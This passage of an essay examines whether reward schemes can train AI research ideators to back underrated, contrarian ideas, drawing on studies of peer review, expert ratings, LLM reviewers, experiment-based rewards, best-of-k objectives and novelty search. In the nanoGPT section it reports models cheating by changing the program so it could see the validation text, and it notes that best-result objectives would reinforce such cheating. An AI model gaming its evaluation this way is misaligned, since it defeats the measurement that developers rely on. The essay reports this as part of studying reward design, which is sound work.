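One could test for bias by comparing novel and conventional proposals that received the same score. If the novel ones later did better, reviewers had underrated them. *The effect of novelty on the future impact of scientific grants* (2019) comes close to this test. It found that, among funded grants, the more novel ones gained more citations. This could be because reviewers held novel proposals to a higher standard, so that only the best were funded, or because novel proposals were better and reviewers scored them accordingly.

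The defence is largely right about averages, but it does not help a contrarian, who needs to know which of the ten ideas is B.

### What averaging removes

Individual reviewers' scores may contain useful information that is lost when they are averaged. The NIH averages its panel's scores, ranks the applications and funds them in order until the money runs out. An idea that two reviewers love and two dislike therefore ranks below one that all four find fairly good.

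Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, asked whether scientists would choose projects this way themselves. They showed biomedical researchers who had won NIH grants the titles and abstracts of four real projects at a time, with scores from 30 invented reviewers for each, and asked them to rank the projects. The researchers preferred projects that divided the reviewers. They would accept an average score 0.1 points worse if the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) was 1 higher.

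Suppose 9 is the best score, one project gets 7, 7, 7 and 7, and another gets 9, 9, 4 and 4. The averages are 7 and 6.5, so the NIH's rule picks the first. The second has a variance of 6.25, which the researchers valued as much as about 0.63 points of average score. That is more than the half-point gap between the averages, so their preferences favor the second project. When Carson and colleagues applied the preferences of those closest to a project's topic to several sets of scores, about 10% of funding decisions changed, compared with about 5% when they used the preferences of the whole sample.

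A developer could easily add such a bonus for disagreement to an AI's reward. But the experiment measured what scientists prefer, not whether divisive projects turn out better. The bonus also might not go to novel ideas. Carson and colleagues expect novel ideas to divide reviewers, but Boudreau and colleagues found no wider spread of scores for novel proposals, and Wadley reports that journal reviewers did not disagree more about novel manuscripts. An idea that all reviewers dislike would get no bonus, because its scores would vary little.

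### How scientists rate ideas from AI

*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how experts rate ideas from language models. The researchers took 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and extracted the puzzle that each paper set out to solve. They had 26 language models propose hypotheses without seeing the authors' own. They asked each paper's author to rate five of these hypotheses, judging each one's novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and their own willingness to adopt it. 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

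When these scientists rated an idea one point more likely to be true, their willingness to adopt it was 0.31 points higher. A one-point higher rating for feasibility went with an increase of 0.13 points, and for novelty, 0.12. So they did not penalise novelty as such, but they cared far more about whether an idea was likely to be true. Probability mattered most in biology and medicine, where failed experiments are expensive, and least in social science. Highly cited scientists were less willing to adopt the ideas, although they did not rate the ideas' quality any lower.

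Scientists also preferred ideas like their own. Bao and colleagues measured the similarity between each AI idea and the author's hypothesis with a language model that converts texts into lists of numbers. The coefficient of similarity on willingness to adopt was 1.28, so an idea that was 0.1 more similar gained about 0.13 points, even compared with ideas that the same author rated equally novel, feasible and probable. Similarity also changed those three ratings. One can roughly combine the effects for an increase of 0.1 in similarity:

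| Route | Change in rating | Weight | Effect on willingness to adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seems more probable | +0.34 | 0.31 | +0.11 |
| Seems more feasible | +0.23 | 0.13 | +0.03 |
| Seems less novel | −0.32 | 0.12 | −0.04 |
| Similarity itself | | | +0.13 |
| Total | | | +0.23 |

A familiar idea loses a little in the ratings for being less novel but gains several times as much for being familiar. Some of that gain may reflect knowledge rather than prejudice. The authors had already finished their papers, so they often knew that the evidence supported their own hypothesis and had good reason to think a similar one probable. This explains the first row better than the last, where the effect remains after adjusting for probability.

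The models also almost never proposed null hypotheses, which state that an effect or relationship does not exist. Human scientists rarely propose them either, but all 26 models, including those that could search the web, proposed them even less often. Bao and colleagues suggest that the models learned this from a literature in which scientists seldom publish null results. They add that proposing an interesting null hypothesis requires knowing what the field expects to find.

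This gap matters for contrarian research because one of the simplest ways to disagree with a field is to say that the effect it studies doesn't exist. A reward can do little to reinforce a claim that a model hardly ever writes. Bao and colleagues also found that the share of abstracts with no null claim had been falling, then rose in medicine and social science after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. They attribute the rise to language models, but the timing alone can't establish that.

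### Training an AI on those ratings

Bao and colleagues used the ratings to train a reward model, starting from Qwen3-14B, an openly available language model with 14 billion parameters. The reward model gives each idea separate scores for novelty, feasibility and probability. It learns from pairs of ideas that the same scientist rated, using the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance that idea 1 beats idea 2 is

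1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)),

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the model's scores. Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. The training also takes account of how far apart the scientist's two ratings were, so it keeps some of the information about margins that the pairwise citation labels threw away.

On unseen pairs, the biology version picked the scientist's higher-rated idea 69% of the time for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. The best existing reward model was close to chance on all three. Bao and colleagues calculated that two reviewers of conference papers agree 61% of the time about which of two submissions is better, but this is only a rough comparison because it involves finished papers and different judges.

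A developer who trained an idea generator against this reward model would have to decide how to combine its three scores. The table shows three invented ideas, scored on the same scale as the scientists' ratings. The last column combines the scores using the weights that best predicted what scientists would adopt.

| Idea | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability | Equal weights | Scientists' weights |
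|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 3 | 7 | 7 | 5.67 | 3.44 |
| Unfamiliar, and right | 8 | 5 | 4 | 5.67 | 2.85 |
| Unfamiliar, but wrong | 8 | 5 | 4 | 5.67 | 2.85 |

With the scientists' weights, the generator would learn to propose familiar ideas. Equal weights would favour neither familiar nor unfamiliar ideas, and with more weight on novelty it would learn to propose unfamiliar ones. So a reward built from expert ratings doesn't have to favour familiar ideas. But the ideas in the last two rows would get the same reward under any weights, because the scientists gave them the same ratings.

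In practice, scientists might rate the right idea as somewhat more probable than the wrong one, in which case the reward would contain some of *U* relative to the field's average view. It is unknown whether they do, because the survey recorded scientists' beliefs about the ideas but did not test the ideas.

The ratings also become outdated. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) warns that if developers tune a system to ratings from one moment, its improvements may vanish when standards change. Bao and colleagues similarly note that their own reward model can capture a community's current taste, but not the arguments through which the community revises it. This limitation matters for contrarian bets because they pay off only after such a revision.

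### Writing papers that pass review

Some AI systems already produce whole papers for review. The best known is The AI Scientist, from Sakana AI and several universities, which generates ideas, runs experiments in code and writes up the results. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) reports that the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025. Reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI but not which ones. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6, which was enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. The other two did not score high enough to be accepted.

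The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so about two of three typical papers would have got in. People had also chosen the most promising outputs at each stage. Jeff Clune, one of the project's leaders, told Scientific American that the papers "are okay but not great" (*An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn't ready*). These results are from 2025 and are weak evidence of what such a system could write now, because the models have improved greatly since.

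The subject of the accepted paper is more relevant here. The paper reported a negative result, which language models seldom propose, because the workshop was about deep learning ideas that had failed and the team had given the system that theme. Reviewers can reward an unusual type of paper if the organisers ask for it, although in this case the organisers chose to depart from convention and the AI followed the theme it was given.

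Lu and colleagues also built an Automated Reviewer, a language model that scores papers, and used it to compare versions of the system. On papers from 2025, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on accepted papers and on rejected papers) was 66%, the same as for human reviewers in an earlier experiment. But it accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for the human reviewers. An AI trained to maximize its scores could therefore be rewarded for a paper that human reviewers would reject.

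### What language-model reviewers favour

Human reviews are too slow and expensive to score the many thousands of ideas that training requires, so a language model will usually do the scoring, and it may be biased. In *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, Thelwall (2026) had two models rate 73,489 articles from 15 health and life science journals. GPT-OSS-120B tended to give higher scores to articles about viruses, genes and cells, and lower scores to articles about surveys, patients and students. Gemma 3 27B tended to give higher scores to different topics, including machine learning, so at least one of the two models must be biased, even if the articles also differed in quality.

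The strongest association was with style. The word "we" appeared in the titles or abstracts of 56% of the articles that GPT-OSS-120B scored above the median and 39% of those below it. An AI trained on such scores might move towards laboratory biology or only start its abstracts with "Here we show". Neither change would make it more contrarian, and moving towards a favoured topic could make it less so.

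Language-model reviewers also seem to pay less attention to originality than human reviewers do. *Mind the Blind Spots* (2025) found that they focused on technical validity and, unlike human experts, largely neglected novelty when listing a paper's weaknesses. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) found that human reviewers criticised papers more heavily than language models did for lack of novelty. A reward based on language-model reviews might not penalise unfamiliar ideas, but it would do little to discourage unoriginal ones. These findings don't establish how well language models can judge novelty when asked directly.

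Two comparisons with human reviewers suggest that language models could underrate the best or most novel work. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) examined 300 submissions to ICLR 2026. Two of the three models resembled human reviewers on rejected papers and ordinary acceptances, but gave comparatively low ratings to papers selected for talks. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Machado of 139 Austrian grant proposals. The human selectors were more likely to favor proposals that people rated as more novel, but GPT-4o was not. The human preference for novelty in this small sample is contrary to what Boudreau and colleagues found.

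Language models may also prefer writing like their own. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), two AI reviewers scored AI-written research proposals almost a point higher, out of 5, than proposals by human experts. Four human reviewers rated the two sets of proposals about equally, though they often disagreed with one another.

### When authors and reviewers adapt to each other

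Reviewers may change their habits when AI makes papers easier to write, which the discussion above does not consider. Liu and colleagues argue that authors and reviewers could then push each other towards worse research. They base this on a mathematical model and simulations with invented numbers, and they collected no data of their own.

In the model, authors choose between work designed for acceptance and exploratory work. Reviewers choose between careful assessment and relying on cheap signals, such as polish and a familiar structure. Acceptance is worth 1 to an author. Work designed for acceptance costs 0.1 to produce and exploratory work costs 0.2. An author's expected gain is the chance of acceptance minus the cost:

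| | Careful review | Review by cheap signals |
|---|---|---|
| Designed for acceptance | 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35 | 0.65 − 0.10 = 0.55 |
| Exploratory | 0.65 − 0.20 = 0.45 | 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25 |

Authors gain more from exploring than from designing their work for acceptance if all reviewers are careful, but not once more than a quarter of reviews rely on easy-to-check signals. When more than half of authors design their work for acceptance, the extra load makes careful reviewing not worth the effort. Authors and reviewers gradually switch to whatever benefits them more, so the community ends up with both exploration and careful review or with neither, depending on where it starts.

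Both outcomes have a 65% acceptance rate. Liu and colleagues assume that an accepted exploratory paper is worth 1 to science and an accepted paper of the other kind is worth 0.6, so the average submission is worth 0.65 in the first case and 0.39 in the second. The 40% loss follows from that assumption. When they raised the 0.6 to 1.2, the supposedly bad outcome became the better one.

The model also assumes that careful reviewers prefer exploratory work, accepting 65% of it compared with 45% of other work. That is doubtful for the most novel proposals, given how the medical school's researchers scored them. If careful reviewers had the opposite preference, designing work for acceptance would be the better strategy under both kinds of review, and more careful reviewing would not restore exploration.

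Data on US research grants are partly consistent with reviewers marking down unfamiliar ideas. Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) describes a study of 5,700 confidential proposals and 131,000 awards from the NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF) between 2021 and 2025. Proposals with stronger signs of AI use were more similar to recently funded work, and Northwestern Innovation Institute's *AI is changing who wins research grants* reports that the similarity was in the ideas as well as the writing. These proposals were more likely to win funding at the NIH, but the study found no significant link between AI use and funding at the NSF. According to Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants, study finds* (2026), the NIH proposals led to more publications but not to a larger number of highly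 cited ones. The study can't establish that reviewers chose these proposals because they were conventional.

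## Do experiments and proof checkers free a model from consensus?

Proof checkers and completed experiments free a model from consensus only in part. Reviewers can mark an idea down for being unfamiliar, but these verifiers give an unpopular idea that works the same score as a popular one that works equally well. They can therefore reward a model for being right when it disagrees with a field about the answer to a question or the method most likely to reach it. They can't reward it for being right about which questions deserve the effort, because somebody has to choose a question before there is anything to verify.

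### Unpopular answers to questions that people chose

Matrix multiplication is the clearest recent case of an unpopular answer. Multiplying two *n* × *n* grids of numbers takes roughly *n*^ω steps when *n* is large, and computer scientists have been trying to find the exponent ω since the late 1960s. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written proof that ω is exactly 9/4. In the blog post *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) recalls colleagues who often expressed "extreme confidence" that ω was 2. A panel of those colleagues might well have given a low score to a proposal to prove otherwise, but their confidence doesn't affect whether the proof is valid.

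Other AI proofs have supported the majority view. Earlier the same month, an AI proved a conjecture that rules out a certain class of speedups from quantum computers. Most experts had not believed in those speedups, according to *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026). We would expect this mixture of results from a reward that depends only on validity, since such a reward doesn't make a model contrarian but also doesn't penalize it when the truth is unpopular.

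It is surprisingly hard to find out what a field expected. Another result from November 2026 disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. A polytope is a flat-sided shape in any number of dimensions, and its diameter is the most edges one may need to follow to get from one corner to another. The conjecture held that the diameter never exceeds some polynomial in the number of sides and dimensions, which would limit how fast it can grow. Although the conjecture was famous, its disproof did not clearly go against a consensus. Huiberts reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that some researchers expected the conjecture to be true, others expected it to be false, and most would not have bet either way.

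The invariant subspace problem is a similar case. It concerns Hilbert spaces, infinite-dimensional versions of ordinary space in which lengths and angles still make sense. A bounded linear operator is a well-behaved rule for moving the points of such a space, and the problem asks whether every such operator must map some smaller closed part of the space, other than the single point zero, into itself. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a counterexample found by its model Claude, so the answer is no. Specialists had tried to prove the opposite. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) recounts that in 2013 Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a proof that the answer was yes, then withdrew it when they could not close a gap. Enflo's *On the Invariant Subspace Problem in Hilbert Spaces* (2023) also argued for yes.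 But a few attempted proofs aren't enough to establish the field's average opinion, and specialists had reasons to suspect either answer, since Enflo had helped to show in the 1980s that the answer is no in the broader class of Banach spaces.

A field can rely on a claim without anyone asking how firmly people believe it. The exponential time hypothesis says that solving 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that researchers studied the hypothesis because it implied that many other problems were hard too. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it. Two researchers soon posted simpler proofs, and a month later Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported another simplification. Perhaps too few people had tried to refute such a useful hypothesis, in which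 case this was an underrated direction. But the simpler proofs are limited evidence for that, because simplifying a proof is much easier than finding one.

Verifiers can also reward unusual methods. In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz describes reading an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard even to solve approximately. Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. The AI's proof relied on a construction that she called "some alien craziness", and she still thought that a more natural one might work. A reviewer would have had good reason to doubt this approach at first, but the proof checker Lean has certified the proof. The counterexample to the invariant subspace problem used a more familiar method. *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* notes that Claude had read a construction from a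 recent OpenAI result on a weaker version of the problem and changed how its pieces fit together.

A Lean certificate shows that the formal statement is true, but people still have to confirm that it is the statement they care about. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) did this by unfolding the definitions, and also ran the proof through three independent checkers. Confirming the statement takes some human judgement, but that judgement hardly depends on whether the answer is popular.

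Consensus can still influence which answers a model tries to prove. Suppose a field is 90% sure that a conjecture is true, and a model that learned from the field's papers spends 90 of its 100 attempts trying to prove it and 10 trying to disprove it. If the conjecture is false and each attempt at a disproof has a 1% chance of working, the model has about a 10% chance of finding one, compared with 63% if it spent all 100 attempts on disproof. A disproof would earn a large reward, but the model would usually not find one. If the developer asks only for a proof, the model earns nothing on a false conjecture however long it works.

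People had also posed all of these questions, some of them decades ago. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls that he posed the polynomial Hirsch problem in 2010 for a public online collaboration that tried to prove or disprove it, and later listed it among projects for mathematicians working with AI. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, adds that OpenAI has not disclosed what it asked the model to do or how much its researchers steered the result. Even if nobody steered the model, a list of famous open problems directly reflects consensus, because a problem becomes famous when many people think it matters.

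These proofs are strong evidence that AI can be right where experts are wrong or undecided, but almost no evidence that it can pick a neglected question. A proof checker wouldn't teach it to do that. If a model could choose its own theorems and got the same reward for each valid proof, it would do best by proving easy ones. To prevent that, the developer would need to score importance, and the usual measures are citations and expert opinion.

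### Paying for results instead of opinions

Most research has no proof checker, but a system can run an experiment and use the measured result as the reward. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built such a system for machine learning. One language model, the ideator, describes an idea in ordinary words, and an automated executor turns the description into an experiment and returns a score. The executor works as follows:

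1. A second language model receives the idea and a working baseline program, and writes ten candidate sets of code changes.
2. If a set of changes can't be applied to the program, the model sees the error and may revise its work twice.
3. The executor takes the first set that can be applied and sends the altered program to a scheduler, which waits for free graphics processors (GPUs).
4. The program runs, and the executor reports its performance, or a failure if the program crashed.

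Si and colleagues gave the ideator two problems. In the pre-training environment, it had to improve the program that trains nanoGPT from scratch. NanoGPT is a small language model with 124 million parameters. Each run lasted 25 minutes on eight GPUs, and the reward was 1 divided by the validation loss, which measures how badly the trained model predicts text it has not seen. In the post-training environment, the ideator had to find a better method than GRPO for teaching a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems. The reward was the share of validation problems that the trained model solved.

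During early development, models cheated several times by changing the program so that nanoGPT had access to the text it was supposed to predict. Si and colleagues therefore froze the evaluation settings for nanoGPT and made the final test reveal one fragment of text at a time. In the other environment, they put the validation code in a file the executor could not alter.

They first tried evolutionary search, which improves the contents of the ideator's prompt without changing the ideator. After an initial batch of ideas, half of the next batch combined and varied earlier ideas that had beaten the baseline. For the other half, the ideator received a random selection of earlier ideas and had to propose something completely different. The share of variations then grew over ten rounds, with 50 ideas per round for GRPO and 80 for nanoGPT.

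| Task | Baseline program | Best from search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics accuracy after post-training (higher is better) | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Time for nanoGPT to reach the target loss (lower is better) | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human result in the first row is the best from a Stanford graduate class that had the same assignment. The human result in the second row comes from a public contest to speed up nanoGPT, and its large lead shows how much the search missed. These experiments used models from late 2025, so current models would probably do better.

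The winning post-training method is a small example of how experimental rewards can credit a departure from standard practice. Claude 4.5 Sonnet found that removing GRPO's clipping rule and another standard correction improved accuracy in this setup, and the executor gave the simpler method full credit. However, several of the ideators' ideas closely resembled papers from the previous three months, although the models had no access to a literature search. Such ideas are respectable for an automated researcher, but they suggest that the ideators often thought along the same lines as other researchers.

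### A better average and no better best

Si and colleagues then used GRPO with the same rewards to train Qwen3-30B to generate ideas. At each step it wrote 256 ideas for the post-training problem or 128 for nanoGPT. Any idea that failed to run got a reward of 0.

The average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 steps on the post-training problem, and from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 steps on nanoGPT. But the best reward in each batch fluctuated with no clear upward trend. Si and colleagues argue that the best reward matters more for discovery, because one breakthrough is worth more than many safe ideas with a good average.

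The ideas became much more alike, an example of diversity collapse. On nanoGPT, two simple changes made up 51 of 128 ideas at the start and 119 by the end. One replaced RMSNorm, a standard component that keeps the numbers inside the network at a steady scale, with the similar LayerNorm. The other averaged the network's parameters over several moments in training. The ideator also wrote much less reasoning before each idea. In the first 20 steps, ideas that followed long reasoning ran successfully less often than ideas that followed short reasoning, probably because they were more complicated.

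The ideator settled on these two changes because they are easy to write and rarely crash, which has little to do with popularity. A difficult idea would have lost out even if the whole field had been enthusiastic about it. But an unpopular direction may have fewer tools and less example code to build on, so penalizing difficulty could easily end up penalizing contrarian ideas. The penalty also depends on which model writes the code. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet implemented its own ideas for the post-training problem, 84% of them ran, compared with 42% when GPT-5 implemented them.

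The rewards on nanoGPT show how strong the penalty for crashing was. The baseline program had a loss of 3.255, for a reward of 0.307, and the best idea in the entire evolutionary search had a loss of 3.141, for a reward of 0.318. Compared with an idea that changed almost nothing, an idea that good would gain 0.011 if it ran and lose 0.307 if it crashed, so it would have to run more than 96% of the time to have a higher average reward. On the post-training problem, where the best accuracy was 69.4% against a baseline of 48.0%, the best idea would have to run more than 69% of the time.

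The same arithmetic suggests that the ideator may mostly have learned to avoid crashes. On the post-training problem, the share of ideas that ran rose from 53% to 71%. If every idea that ran had merely matched the baseline's 0.48, that increase alone would have raised the average from 0.253 to 0.343.

There is also some evidence that the best ideas came from a type that did worse on average. Si and colleagues sorted the ideas from the evolutionary search into changes to settings, such as how fast the network learns, and algorithmic changes, which required new code. The table gives the nanoGPT losses for ideas that ran (lower is better).

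| Ideator | Average, settings | Average, algorithmic | Best, settings | Best, algorithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.254 | 3.894 | 3.195 | 3.170 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 3.251 | 3.679 | 3.208 | 3.208 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 3.329 | 3.419 | 3.147 | 3.141 |

For all three models, algorithmic ideas did worse on average than changes to settings, but the best algorithmic idea did at least as well as the best settings change. The best algorithmic result was this good partly because the models proposed many more algorithmic ideas, which gave more chances of an exceptional result. Training on the average result would still teach each model to adjust settings.

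Si and colleagues tried three remedies, all on the post-training problem, and stopped each early because they saw no clear gain:

- They added a changing selection of earlier ideas and results to the prompt. The rewards did not improve significantly.
- They paid a bonus of up to 0.3 for longer output. The ideator's reasoning stopped shrinking, but the total reward did not rise.
- They subtracted a penalty when an idea shared many words with ideas from the previous step. The ideas stayed as varied as before, and the results improved about as much as they had without the penalty.

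The last attempt is a simple form of novelty bonus. It measures overlap in words, so a model could reduce the penalty by describing an old idea in new terms. Even a bonus that measured variety perfectly would leave the rest of the reward unchanged, and crashes would still count heavily against any ambitious idea.

### Why the average favours safe ideas

Suppose a model can propose a safe idea that always scores 0.25, or a bold one that scores 1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 0. The averages are 0.25 and 0.05. If the model gets 64 tries and keeps only the best result, 64 safe ideas still give 0.25. With 64 bold ones, the chance that at least one succeeds is

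1 − 0.95⁶⁴ = 0.96,

so the expected best score is 0.96. The bold idea is five times worse by the average and almost four times better by the best result. It overtakes the safe idea from six tries upwards.

GRPO favors the type of idea that scores higher on average. In 81% of groups with four safe and four bold ideas, no bold idea succeeds. The safe ideas then score 0.25 each and the bold ones 0. The group's average is 0.125, so each safe idea has an advantage of +1 and each bold idea has −1. In another 17%, exactly one bold idea succeeds, which raises the average to 0.25 and gives the safe ideas an advantage of zero. The successful idea gets +2.45 and the three failures get −0.82 each, so the bold ideas' advantages also sum to zero. Bold ideas have a positive total advantage only in the remaining 1% or so of groups, where two or more succeed.

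A single success could still make the bold approach worthwhile if the model learned to repeat it. An idea for speeding up nanoGPT that works once should work again, so repeating it would raise both the average and the best score. GRPO strongly reinforces such an idea when it appears, but one example among 128 or 256 has a limited effect on the model, and the many failures meanwhile make similar ideas rarer. He and colleagues saw something like this in theorem proving, where training almost never made the rarest correct proofs more likely.

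### Objectives that reward the best result

The natural response is to train the model for its best result instead of its average. For *k* ideas with rewards *R*₁ to *R*ₖ, the max@k objective is

*J* = expected value of max(*R*₁, …, *R*ₖ).

Developers can train a model on this directly by changing how they assign credit. With a group of *k* ideas, each idea's advantage is the amount by which the group's best score would fall without it:

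*A*ᵢ = max(all rewards) − max(all rewards except *R*ᵢ).

In the group of eight, if every bold idea fails, the four safe ideas tie for best. Removing any one idea leaves the best score unchanged, so all eight advantages are zero. If one bold idea succeeds, its advantage is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and the other seven get zero. This never pushes the model towards the safe idea at the expense of the bold one, and it doesn't penalise failures. However, learning is slow, because the model learns nothing from 81% of these groups.

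When a reward is either 0 or 1, as with a proof checker, max@k becomes pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

A small increase in *p* raises the average reward by the same amount whatever *p* is, but it raises pass@k by *k*(1 − *p*)ᵏ⁻¹ times that amount. For *k* = 64, this factor is about 60 when *p* is 0.001, 2.5 when *p* is 0.05, and practically zero when *p* is 0.5. Unlike ordinary training, training for pass@k therefore concentrates on problems the model rarely solves. Si and colleagues cite earlier findings, from other areas with verifiers, that pass@k can stagnate or even fall after reinforcement learning.

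A risk-seeking policy gradient, which Petersen and colleagues (2021) used in *Deep symbolic regression* to search for formulas that fit data, ignores most of the batch. It maximizes the average of the top share ε of results:

*J* = expected value of *R*, given that *R* is in the top ε.

With ε at 5%, the bold idea scores 1 and the safe one 0.25. With ε at 20%, the top fifth of the bold idea's results contains one success for every three failures, so the bold idea also scores 0.25. The developer has to choose ε, and the right choice depends on how rare successes are, which nobody knows in advance.

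A smoother option is to give every result some weight but increase the weight steeply with the reward:

*J* = (1/β) × log(expected value of *e*^(β*R*)).

When β is close to zero, this is the ordinary average, and as β grows it approaches the best possible result. The bold idea scores higher than the safe one when β is above about 3.3. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) uses an exponential objective of this kind to keep training a model on the single problem it is trying to solve, where one excellent solution is worth more than many good ones. It reports new best results on several tasks, including a mathematical problem posed by Paul Erdős and writing fast GPU programs, some of which ran up to twice as fast as earlier ones. Each task already had a numerical score, so these results don't show that the method can choose a research direction.

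| Objective | Safe idea | Bold idea |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Best of 64 | 0.25 | 0.96 |
| Average of the top 5% | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Average of the top 20% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Exponential, β = 1 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Exponential, β = 10 | 0.25 | 0.70 |

All of these objectives reward risk rather than disagreement with the field. But a model that has stopped proposing long shots can't learn which ones the field has underrated, so removing the penalty for failure is useful even if it doesn't identify them.

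Rewarding the best result also makes measurement errors more harmful. If 64 ideas are equally good and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the idea with the highest score will appear about 2.3 points better than it is. Cheating is a bigger problem, because a program that lets nanoGPT see the answers would get the highest score in its batch, and an objective based only on the highest scores would reinforce it most. Developers can repeat the measurements for the top ideas and inspect their code, but this takes extra work.

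### Slow tests and missing metrics

The bold idea looks good only because failed tries take little time and compute. A 95% chance of at least one success requires 59 tries, which on nanoGPT would take just under 200 GPU-hours, within reach of a university group. If each try were a three-year field study, 59 tries would take 177 years of work. Training a model takes far more compute than a single search. The 68 training steps on nanoGPT involved 8,704 ideas, or up to 29,000 GPU-hours if every one ran for its full 25 minutes. Collecting 8,704 laboratory results to train an ideator in biology would take a long time.

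Developers can shorten the tests. Si and colleagues, for example, trained a small network for 25 minutes, but they acknowledge that the best ideas at this scale may not help larger networks or work on other data. An idea that only works in large networks would also look useless after 25 minutes. Changing the objective can't settle whether such small tests count as early evidence for an unpopular direction, because max@k selects the best measured score even if the wrong ideas score highest.

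Some research directions have no metric. Both of these environments started from a number that the field already wanted to improve, and the ideator could disagree only about how to improve it. Suppose a researcher suspects that validation loss is a poor guide to whether a language model is useful, and wants to study something else. That project would probably score below the baseline in the nanoGPT environment, because it would spend its 25 minutes on something other than lowering the loss. The researcher could propose a new metric, but somebody would have to decide whether it was worth improving, and no result from the old experiment could settle that.

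## Can novelty itself be the reward?

If no existing metric suits a new direction, a developer could stop measuring progress and reward a model for doing something different from before. Researchers in evolutionary computation, which improves programs by randomly changing them and keeping some of the variants, have tried this since 2008. On some problems, a search for novelty found a solution far more often than a search that rewarded progress toward one. A novel idea isn't necessarily contrarian, but unpopular directions should contain many ideas that nobody has tried, so a model that seeks novelty might come across more good contrarian bets.

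### A search that ignores the goal

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested this method, novelty search, on a simulated robot in a maze. A small neural network steered the robot, using sensors that measured the distance to nearby walls and showed the rough direction of the goal. An evolutionary program bred these networks, starting with simple ones and gradually adding connections. Normally such a program favours the networks whose robots finish nearest the goal. Novelty search replaces that rule with these steps:

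1. The program runs a robot and records a description of its behaviour. In the maze, this was just the place where the robot stopped.
2. It finds the *k* most similar behaviours among the other robots and in an archive of behaviours that were novel when they first appeared.
3. It calculates the robot's novelty, which is the average distance to these neighbours: ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) × [dist(*x*, μ₁) + … + dist(*x*, μₖ)].
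4. It lets the most novel robots' networks reproduce, and adds a behaviour to the archive if its novelty exceeds a threshold.

A robot scores well if it stops where no robot has stopped before, and badly if it stops in a corner where many have, even if that corner is closer to the goal. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that reached the goal.

| Maze | Novelty search | Rewarding closeness to the goal | Random selection |
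|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

The hard maze has dead ends that lead close to the goal, so a robot must first move away from the goal to reach it. Lehman and Stanley call such problems deceptive. Rewarding closeness to the goal was no better here than choosing parents at random, because it kept breeding robots that got stuck in the dead ends.

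*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) suggests that fixed goals may limit what this kind of search can achieve. Lehman and Stanley argue that the more ambitious the goal, the less useful a measure of progress towards it is for deciding what to do next. The intermediate discoveries that lead to it, which they call stepping stones, may look nothing like the goal. One of their examples is the finger trap, a woven tube that grips both index fingers. To get free, one has to push the fingers together, which at first seems to make things worse.

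If they are right, this matters for contrarian bets because a field's estimate *C* of a direction presumably depends on whether it seems to lead towards something the field wants. Stepping stones that don't seem to lead there would get a low *C* despite having a large unseen value *U*. Nobody can identify them in advance, so novelty search rewards whatever is new, in the hope that this includes the stepping stones.

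The website Picbreeder is a well-known example. Its users bred pictures by choosing their favourites from sets of random variants, and could continue from pictures that others had published. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, trace one picture of a car back through a frog and an eye to a face. Someone who set out to breed a car would have had no reason to choose the face. Earle and colleagues also note that evolution aimed directly at known Picbreeder images fails to recreate them. But although Picbreeder's users had no fixed goal, they judged which pictures were worth keeping rather than choosing whatever was most novel.

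### A maze without walls

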